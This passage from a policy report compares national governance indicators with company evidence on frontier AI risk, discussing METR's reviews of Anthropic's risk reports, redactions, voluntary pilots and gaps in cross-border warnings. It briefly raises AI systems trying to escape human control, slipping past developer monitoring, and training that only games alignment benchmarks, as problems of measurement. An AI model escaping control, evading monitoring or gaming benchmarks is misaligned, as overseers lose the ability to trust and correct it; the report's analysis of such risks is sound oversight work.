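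Company evidence has serious weaknesses too, most obviously that outside reviewers have limited access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact it, although it removed nothing. METR received much more non-public data for a later review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up its competitors. Readers can therefore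 check only part of the evidence for METR's conclusions.

Coverage of developers is also narrow. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside four American companies that took part voluntarily: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. The pilot supports that view, since a company's staff may use a model internally before the public can, but it provides no evidence about companies that declined or were not asked.

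Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are also no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Goodhart's law applies here as it does to governments' scores. An expert reading a company's evidence therefore still has to make a judgement, which can be wrong.

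The two kinds of evidence answer different questions.

| Question | Evidence about countries | Evidence about companies and models |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers report serious incidents to this government? | Yes, from its laws | No |
| Has a regulator ever stopped or restricted an AI system? | Yes, if it publishes its decisions | Only for the company concerned |
| Could this model slip past its developer's monitoring? | No | Partly, through tests and internal records |
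| Does low risk depend on safeguards or on limited capability? | No | As an expert judgement |
| Would neighbouring countries receive a warning? | Yes, from agreements and joint exercises | No |

### What national data are still needed for

Governments make the law, and some of the most important gaps are in what governments have done. METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence because the company agreed to show it. Only a government can make such access compulsory for every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that would refuse. No company can set up a national incident reporting system or a warning network between states. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of its countries have stable arrangements for cross-border warnings and exercises. This is a gap in government action, whether or not it correlates with harm.

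National institutions can also produce evidence about models. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a report on trends based on its tests of more than 30 frontier systems, as the World Internet Conference notes. An indicator of whether a country has such an institute, and whether it publishes results on named models, is therefore more relevant to severe risks than a general score for AI strategies.

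The share of countries with a given control is a poor summary when the risks come from a few developers, because each country counts equally. About a fifth of the 24 countries, or roughly five, have stable control over deployment, which includes the power to suspend or withdraw a system and a record of having used it. If the five include the United States and China, those controls apply where developers train nearly all frontier models. If they include neither, developers can train and use those models internally without facing such control at home. The share is a fifth in both cases, so someone writing about severe risks should look up the tiers of those two countries first.
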